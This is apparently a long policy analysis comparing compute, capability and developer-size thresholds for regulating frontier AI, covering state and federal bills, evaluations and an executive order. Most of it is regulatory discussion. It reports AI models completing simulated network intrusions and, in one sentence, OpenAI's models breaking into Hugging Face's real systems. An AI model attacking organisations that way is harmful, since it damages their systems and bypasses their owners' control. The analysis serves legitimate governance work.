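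It is harder to say which way a threshold should move. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, since the same compute then produces a more capable model. But they also bring smaller developers above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Evidence that models of a certain size are safe, or better defences against misuse, would also be reasons to raise it. Heim and Koessler criticise the AI Act for listing hardware efficiency alongside algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend its threshold. More efficient chips let more companies afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but they do not make the resulting model more dangerous.

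### Fixed thresholds and thresholds that follow the frontier

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Biden order, so it applied to future models. A relative threshold would move with the frontier, for example by covering every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far.

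Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover. They expected the total compute available for AI to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, a weighted average of 3.4, from a published forecast, and 6.3, the historical growth in the training compute of models in Epoch's database. They then assigned 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

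Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, assuming that the pattern from 2023 would continue. That year, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 percent of the compute, and models in the next tenfold band down used roughly a tenth as much. Kumar and Manning filled each band with randomly chosen models until its compute ran out. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, varying the uncertain inputs. The table shows the median results, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

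| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year-end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year-end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The fixed-threshold columns show running totals, while the last column counts only one year's new models. For 2028 alone, the medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP, compared with 15 near the frontier.

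The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays level as total compute grows, because the total cancels out. Suppose the largest run takes a sixth of the year's training compute and these models together take 90 percent, or 5.4 times as much as the largest run. If their average size is 40 percent of the largest, there are about 14 of them, whether the year's total is 10^27 or 10^29 FLOP. The count does depend on how concentrated the industry is. With the other assumptions unchanged, the count would be four or five if the largest run took half the compute, and 45 if it took a twentieth.

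The available counts give the forecast mixed support. Epoch counted 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and about 30 in April 2025. At that pace there would be about 45 by the end of 2025, which matches the forecast's median. For 10^26 FLOP, the forecast may be too high. It has at least 12 models above that level by the end of 2026 in 95 percent of simulations, but there were two publicly available ones in April 2025, and the more recent Mondaq analysis of the Illinois law mentions only a handful. These low counts are weak evidence, though, because outsiders can miss models.

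Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its 90 percent range. The test was not very demanding, because they had drawn several inputs from the same years and some ranges were wide. For 2023, the range was 36 to 128 models above 10^23 FLOP, and the observed count was 54. The database includes only notable models, so the medians are probably too low for the smaller sizes. On the other hand, some of the models will never be on sale in Europe, so the AI Act will not apply to them.

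A steady number of models would help a regulator plan its staffing, but a relative threshold has two drawbacks. First, developers need to know the size of the largest run, which a competitor may keep secret. A regulator could reduce this problem by announcing a figure every three months, if it had the information. Second, a model does not become safer when a competitor trains a larger one. If the largest run grew from 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, a threshold at a tenth of that size would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26. A new model trained with 10^26 FLOP, which the old threshold would have covered, would then escape scrutiny.

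The AI Act combines the two approaches. It sets its threshold at a fixed number but defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler conclude that the Commission should move the threshold as the frontier moves. That makes sense if the aim is to study whatever is new and poorly understood. If the aim is to control a known hazard, such as help with making a weapon, the threshold should stay at the level where the hazard begins, even if that means regulating more models.

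### Why a ban would need a much lower threshold

Some proposed international agreements would ban training runs that exceed a compute threshold. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the limits in a model treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty would halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers could build it safely. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to declare it and obtain approval, and the treaty body could monitor or pause it. People could keep using existing models of any size, but could not give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

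A run at the 10^24 ceiling would cost around $1 million. Three models in the database that Kumar and Manning used had passed that ceiling by the end of 2021, and DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that much compute. MIRI does not consider even today's frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense. It chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and by the time tests detected superintelligence, it might be impossible to contain.

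The ceiling also accounts for improvements in training methods. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and it imagines the treaty taking effect in one to two years. By then, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 3 to 9 × 10^24 today. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training.

Low limits are harder to enforce because a run on 1,000 chips is much less noticeable than one on 100,000. MIRI calculates that a cluster of 16 H100s, the size at which monitoring would begin, would take 730 days to reach the treaty's ceiling on training compute if the chips ran at their full 16-bit peak. At 40 percent utilisation it would take five years, so a single small cluster threatens the treaty less than a large hidden one.

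Pistillo and colleagues cite two proposals from 2023 for a prohibition above 10^24 FLOP and a less strict one from The Future Society, a policy organisation, that would put a possible prohibition at 10^26 FLOP.

Heim and Koessler say that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, so that heavy burdens fall on few developers. MIRI combines the strictest possible requirement, a ban, with a very low threshold. The positions differ because they assume different consequences if the threshold is wrong. If a reporting threshold is too low, some developers do unnecessary tests, and if it is too high, the regulator overlooks a model that it may still be able to investigate later. But if the threshold for a ban is too high, someone may legally complete a training run that the treaty is meant to prevent, and there is no second filter to catch it.

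A ban therefore needs a wide safety margin. MIRI acknowledges that too low a limit would sacrifice a great deal of value, and its ceiling would rule out new models of a size that companies have trained for years without catastrophe. The case for accepting that loss depends on whether superintelligence could arrive soon and prove impossible to contain. A reporting duty is much easier to justify, because the only premise it needs is that some large models might be dangerous enough to examine.

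## The case for measuring capability directly

Critics of compute thresholds, such as Joshua Achiam, a longtime safety researcher at OpenAI, want the law to apply to models based on what they can do. They argue that compute correlates only loosely with risk, which supporters of compute thresholds concede. A model that can break into a company's network is dangerous no matter how much compute it took to train.

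Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that compute appeals to governments because they need simple units. Governments once replaced inconsistent local measures with standard ones such as the kilogram, and operation counts make AI manageable in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that training a model to reason can bring large gains for relatively little compute, so a future model could stay below a compute threshold and still far exceed the capabilities the threshold was meant to identify.

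Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that rules without a compute threshold would punish start-ups and entrench the largest companies. A small developer would have to pay for tests just to learn whether the law applied to it. Compute, which developers can estimate before training, also helps governments prepare for abilities that no model has yet.

These objections are more serious for some measures than for others. A regulator can calculate an index from published scores at almost no cost, but the index is a poor measure of any particular danger. A laboratory trial with volunteers measures a danger much more directly but takes months.

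### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

The leading developers already use capability thresholds in their own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describe dangerous abilities in words and set out the safeguards each one requires. California's Senate Bill 53 builds on this practice by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework, but it lets them define the capability thresholds.

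OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, because the model could do damage before release.

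On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it said Astra was its first model at that level, and it began releasing the model two days later. It restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Reaching the Critical level therefore limited access to some capabilities but did not stop the release. The August warning shows that a developer can test unfinished versions of a model and act before release, though not as early as a compute estimate would allow.

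In a separate evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on challenges that include finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63 percent on Easy challenges (against 14 percent for Sol), 30 percent on Medium (against 15) and 39 percent on Hard (against 17). Neither model solved a challenge in the top grade, Elite. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the grades are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

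These results are consistent with a large increase in capability, but they don't settle whether Astra is Critical. An evaluator who reads "many hardened systems" as something like the Elite challenges would hesitate to call it Critical, while one who gives more weight to complete attacks from a single instruction might not. OpenAI avoids this disagreement only because it makes the decision itself. If a statute used OpenAI's wording, two honest evaluators could reach different legal results from the same evidence.

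### Capability indices

A capability index combines many tests into one number. The difficulty is that developers report results on different tests, and tests differ in how hard they are. Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues describe the solution behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They borrow a model from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers:

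expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is the slope, which determines how quickly scores on that test rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. Suppose two tests have difficulties of 140 and 160 and the same slope of 0.1.

| Model's ability | Expected score, test with difficulty 140 | Expected score, test with difficulty 160 |
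|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 12% |
| 150 | 73% | 27% |
| 160 | 88% | 50% |
| 180 | 98% | 88% |

In practice Epoch has only the scores, so it searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the expected scores as close as possible to the reported ones. If a new model scores 50 percent on the harder test, its estimated ability is 160, and Epoch can compare it with older models that took only the easier one. An index needs a supply of hard tests because easier ones distinguish less well between strong models. In the table, raising ability from 160 to 180 adds only ten points on the easier test but 38 on the harder one.

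The numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling every gap between ability and difficulty while halving every slope. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A law could set a threshold at 150, but it would have to name an edition of the index. Otherwise, a new test or corrected score could shift the estimates for existing models and move one from just below the threshold to above it, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

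An index can pick out models near the frontier, as a compute threshold does, but it also reflects improvements in methods. It is a poor basis for a duty tied to a specific harm, because a model that excels at mathematics and one that excels at hacking can have the same overall score.

### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, expresses capability in working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues had skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long they took. They then ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model:

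probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from four to eight. At t = h the probability of success is 50 percent, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

METR's 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80 percent. That happens when β × (log₂ h − log₂ t) equals 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, where h is the 50 percent horizon, t is the task length and β is the steepness of the curve. For a model with a 50 percent horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is 2.3 halvings shorter, or about 48 minutes. If β is 1.2, it is about an hour and 48 minutes. Two models with the same 50 percent horizon can therefore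 differ a great deal in how far anyone should trust them with routine work.

A four-hour horizon describes performance on tasks like METR's, and does not show that the model can do any job that takes a person half a day. Nor is it the time the model spends working, which may be only minutes. The appropriate success rate depends on the decision. An agency that processes benefit claims needs high reliability, and even 80 percent would be too low, but a criminal may be able to keep trying. The example model with β at 0.6 would succeed on a 16-hour task 23 percent of the time, and five independent attempts would give a 73 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, and a failed one may alert the victim, but a safety threshold based on high reliability would still miss some dangerous models.

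The method also no longer has enough long tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task set, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. A regulator could still tell that such a model was above a 16-hour threshold, but not how far above.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates a similar horizon for cybersecurity tasks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon at 80 percent reliability was doubling every eight months, then revised that to 4.7 months in February 2026. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster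 trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a one-off jump or a new rate. Anyone who sets a threshold by projecting a horizon forward has to allow for errors of this size.

### Attacks on a simulated network

Separate tasks cannot show whether a model can link them into a complete attack. To test this, AISI's experts build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services with weaknesses for an attacker to exploit in sequence. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI counts how many steps a model completes, so it can measure progress long before any model finishes the attack.

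AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The results depend on how many tokens the tester allows. AISI gave the strongest models up to 100 million tokens per run, and models kept making progress as the limit rose. A legal threshold based on a range would have to specify the token limit, or a developer could report a low result by stopping early.

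The range was a useful test of frontier models for only a few months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results for a much harder successor with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI gave the models a machine on the network but no login details for it. Their only goal was to obtain the credentials of the research division's chief administrator account. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

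Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy at 15.4 hours, 73 million tokens and $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's cyber time horizon estimate used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that limit, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would have ended about 3 percent of the way through, and AISI would probably have recorded a failure.

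AISI's result could overstate the danger because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and one of Windows' main protections for credentials was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI intended. The result could also understate the danger, since AISI expects that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve on it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

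Even a realistic range only simulates real conditions. The UK government, which is trying out frontier models in its own cyber defence, warns in *When AI leaves the lab* that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real use.

### Trials that measure outcomes

Some dangers depend on what a person can do with a model that they could not do without it. The most direct evidence of this comes from a randomised trial, which gives a random subset of participants access to the model.

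Hong and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory on tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use language models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the primary endpoint was completion of the whole workflow.

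In the group with language models, four of about 76 people (5.2 percent) completed the task, compared with five of about 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The difference is far from statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the models were useless. A standard approximation puts the true effect between a fall of about nine percentage points and a rise of about six, and a six-point rise would have nearly doubled the completion rate.

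The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. The group with language models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. On cell culture, 69 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that a novice with a language model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

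The trial is good evidence that a high score on a biology quiz does not prove a model can turn a novice into a capable laboratory worker. It is much weaker evidence about current systems. The participants used models from mid-2025, which predate Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Newer models might give better instructions or detect more of a novice's mistakes, and people may have become better at using models. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have reported results.

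This delay is hard to avoid. A trial needs a laboratory, volunteers, safety precautions and several months, while developers keep releasing new models. Regulators therefore turn to cheaper substitutes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. The company Scale AI developed it with the US government's AI testing centre and released it in October 2026. Across roughly 30 frontier models, typical accuracy was about 50 percent, and the best models reached about 67 percent. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. DualChem is meant to measure how much a model could help a novice, but no novice takes part, so it cannot show whether a correct answer leads to a successful experiment.

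### Executive Order 14409

The US government has adopted the purest capability threshold so far. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, contains no compute figure. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for assessing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets it, after consulting other officials.

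The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it. Access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. It covers only cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not meet the threshold.

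The text of the order is public, but the tests, the threshold and the framework are not. The White House told reporters that it had met the 1 August deadline, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Days later it showed the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, but did not let them scan or photograph the document. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

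Outsiders know the framework's contents only from leaks. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the framework, that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or such a risk. Excluding open models, whose weights anyone can download, departs from regulating by capability, because an open model could pass the same cyber tests and still escape review. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions close to release, which makes the tests more representative but leaves less time to fix any problems they reveal.

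In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), Merve Hickok accepts one reason for keeping the benchmark secret, which is that publishing it would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test. But Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the government's own auditors no role, so nobody outside can judge whether the NSA applies its threshold consistently. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense (2026), points out that access is voluntary but designation is not. The NSA can designate a model using a benchmark that its developer can neither see nor contest.

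A dispute in June illustrated the problem. Ten days after the order, before the framework existed, the administration directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for every customer but maintained that the security concern did not justify the measure. The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) also reports a letter in which more than 100 cybersecurity specialists argued that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". A shared test could check that claim about relative capability, but with a classified test, the public had to rely on what the two sides said. The government later worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned to the market (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling':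 White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

The public may now get less information than it did before the order. Officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

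The framework also lacks a process for companies to report publicly on real incidents their models cause before release, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September. Incident reports would be the most direct measure of outcomes. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which showed more clearly than any laboratory test could that a model was able to attack a real organisation.

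AI has also had a real effect on cryptography. On 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency said in a joint statement that AI developers had disclosed discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use. The agencies concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that they did not identify the affected systems. A bank that relies on such cryptography therefore lacks the evidence it would need to check whether its own systems are at risk.

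## The case for measuring the size of the developer

Compute thresholds and capability tests both apply to individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should instead regulate any company that spends enough on AI development, whichever models it has trained. Ball has also called compute thresholds ineffective in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

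Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument is that much of the risk does not come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Dozens of small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, even though each took little compute to train. Two models can also be riskier together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose most capable agent lacks secret biological data that a weaker model in the same company has. A regulator who assessed the models one at a time could miss the danger of combining them.

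One argument for measuring the size of the developer is that AI developers resemble banks. American law often regulates financial companies by size, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates medicines one by one, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI models are more like a bank's products, since developers keep changing them and must keep defending them against new attacks.

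Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult because developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and add software around them. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company could report at fixed intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found, and report major decisions in between. If one of its models produced a more efficient design, the next model might fall below a compute threshold, but the company would still have to report.

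These are good reasons to impose duties on the whole company, but they don't show that its size should determine whether the law applies. California uses compute to identify frontier developers, then requires the large ones to manage risks from their internal use of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a compute trigger with company-wide duties would bring many of the same benefits, and call it a possible intermediate step.

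### Spending as a trigger

Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion, a figure they offer only as an illustration, on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Because planned spending counts, a company can know whether it is covered before it trains anything.

Spending also leaves records that outsiders already check. Auditors examine the accounts of public companies, and investors usually expect audited accounts from large private ones. But those accounts do not normally report advanced AI research as a separate item. Suppose a company spends $1.6 billion a year on a computing cluster that it uses both to develop models and to serve customers. The statute applies if the company attributes 65 percent of that cost ($1.04 billion) to development, but not if it attributes 60 percent ($960 million). Two honest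 accountants could disagree by that much, as could two people counting operations.

### How the state laws combine revenue with compute

California treats a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. The definitions do not limit revenue to AI, so car sales count if the developer or one of its affiliates is a carmaker.

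Like California, New York and Illinois apply a revenue test only to large frontier developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the definitions in all three states largely match a federal draft that uses $500 million. California's bill originally set the threshold at $100 million. Its sponsors raised it in response to opposition, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The threshold is therefore a political compromise rather than an estimate of the size at which a developer becomes dangerous.

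The revenue test substantially changes a developer's duties. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that every frontier developer in California must publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The civil penalties it describes, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers, so the state has less leverage over a smaller developer that ignores its duties.

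A rich company with efficient models can escape the law altogether. Llama 3.1 405B is too small to make Meta a frontier developer by itself, although Meta's revenue is far above $500 million. A laboratory with little revenue can train a much larger model and have only the basic duties, because money from investors is not revenue. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its first funding round, according to Cravath (2026). If a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $145 million, DeepSeek could pay for about 50 such runs with that funding, without any sales.

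### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which proposes federal rules for developers that meet both of these criteria:

- They develop models that require more than 10^25 training FLOP.
- They earn more than $500 million a year in AI-derived revenue, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

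Quartz (2026) reported the same figures. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, but the size test is better targeted. A carmaker's car sales would not count, and a laboratory with no sales would meet the test if it spent enough on research. Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria every year. It also suggests a capability threshold may make sense later if dangerous models come to need less compute.

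Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, also takes the size test from the framework. The framework is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic intends, but the bill's scope depends on its exact wording, which could differ from the framework's.

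Critics of the draft focused on other provisions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that they complained that evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would find it hard to block a dangerous model. Anthropic promised to rewrite the section that would override state laws.

### Two rival federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes the draft's two tiers of developer, both of which have a revenue test. A developer with revenue of $50 million or less would not count as a frontier developer, whereas the state laws impose at least basic duties on anyone who trains a large enough model.

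In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which combines revenue and spending to measure a developer's size. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A licensed organisation would also assess whether a very large developer's precautions were adequate.

| Proposal or law | Compute | Size test | Period |
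|---|---|---|---|
| California, large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million gross revenue | Preceding calendar year |
| Great American AI Act, frontier developer | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million gross revenue | Preceding calendar year |
| Great American AI Act, large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million gross revenue | Preceding calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Preceding 36 months |
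| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion gross revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Preceding 36 months |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | One year |

The next table applies these tests to four invented developers to show how much the results differ. It assumes each developer's yearly figures have been the same for three years. "Yes" means the developer would be a large developer or, in Anthropic's framework, a covered one.

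| Developer | California | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker: $20 billion revenue, none from AI; $300 million a year on AI; a model at 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Investor-funded laboratory: $10 million revenue; $2 billion a year on AI; a model at 3 × 10^26 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Efficient AI company: $3 billion AI revenue; $1.5 billion a year on AI; largest model at 6 × 10^25 | No | No | No | Yes |
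| Start-up: $40 million revenue; $60 million a year on AI; a model at 2 × 10^25 | No | No | No | No |

The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers leave out an investor-funded laboratory that spends $6 billion over three years, six times the amount required, because its sales are too low. This is a serious omission. Replacing "and" with "or" between the spending and revenue tests would include the laboratory, but the revenue threshold would then have to rise, because $50 million over three years is very little.

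The FRONTIER Act also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made models below 10^26 operations dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover their developers.

### Would a 10^25 threshold burden small developers?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objects to the lower compute threshold. On 17 October he wrote that Anthropic's draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold could impose costs on smaller developers that richer competitors would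 absorb more easily. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

The scope of a rule matters more if its duties are heavy. Amodei's outline includes risk assessments before training and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

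Sacks would be right if compute were the only test. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes compute thresholds as sparing small developers, referring to training runs that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $15 million, which many start-ups can raise.

The framework also requires a developer to pass the size test. To be covered, a start-up that spent $15 million on its largest run would need more than $500 million in AI revenue, or a research budget more than 60 times the cost of that run. Under the June wording, the rules would therefore not apply to such a start-up, or to most companies in Silicon Valley.

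Sacks's word "eventually" is harder to dismiss. The framework does not define AI-derived revenue, so a software company that added an AI assistant to every subscription might have to count all its subscription income. It also leaves unclear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's large model has developed a model above the threshold. On a broad reading of both terms, an established software company that is neither a small developer nor a frontier one could fall under the rules after a modest fine-tuning project. The agency could also bring in smaller companies by lowering the size test in its annual review. A bill could address these problems by defining both terms clearly and limiting the agency's power to lower the test.

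*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to government approval of models. The European Union's strict liability rules start on 9 December. Liability needs no threshold for compute or size, because a court considers a particular product after it has caused harm. The prospect of damages may encourage a company to test its models, but it does not give a regulator any results to examine before harm occurs.

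### Moving activity between affiliates

A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its work among subsidiaries. For example, three subsidiaries could spend $400 million each, or $1.2 billion together, without any of them reaching a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American courts and regulators already deal with such arrangements. Courts can disregard the separation between a company and its owner, for example, and labour law can treat several businesses as one employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be obvious, because so few companies are at the frontier.

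California and the two federal bills address the problem by adding up the figures for affiliates. Anthropic's framework does not mention affiliates in its criteria. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate requires control "through an intermediary", whereas California's also covers direct control. Read literally, the Act's definition omits a laboratory that its parent owns directly, so the parent's revenue would not count. A court might well reject that reading, and Congress could prevent it by adding the word "directly".

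California's rule also has a gap, since it adds up affiliates' revenue but does not mention their compute. If one subsidiary used 8 × 10^25 operations for the first run and another used 4 × 10^25 for post-training, the total for the finished model would be 1.2 × 10^26, but neither subsidiary would have used more than 10^26. A regulator would probably argue that they acted as one developer, but the definition does not settle the question.

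Revenue from sales through independent companies is harder to count. A laboratory could sell its models through a distributor that it neither owns nor controls. If customers paid $900 million and the distributor passed on half, the laboratory might report only $450 million, depending on how accounting rules treated the sale.

### Why revenue lags capability

A developer can use a dangerous model internally for months before it sells access to anyone. Revenue from the model comes only after release, and a test based on the previous calendar year's revenue adds further delay.

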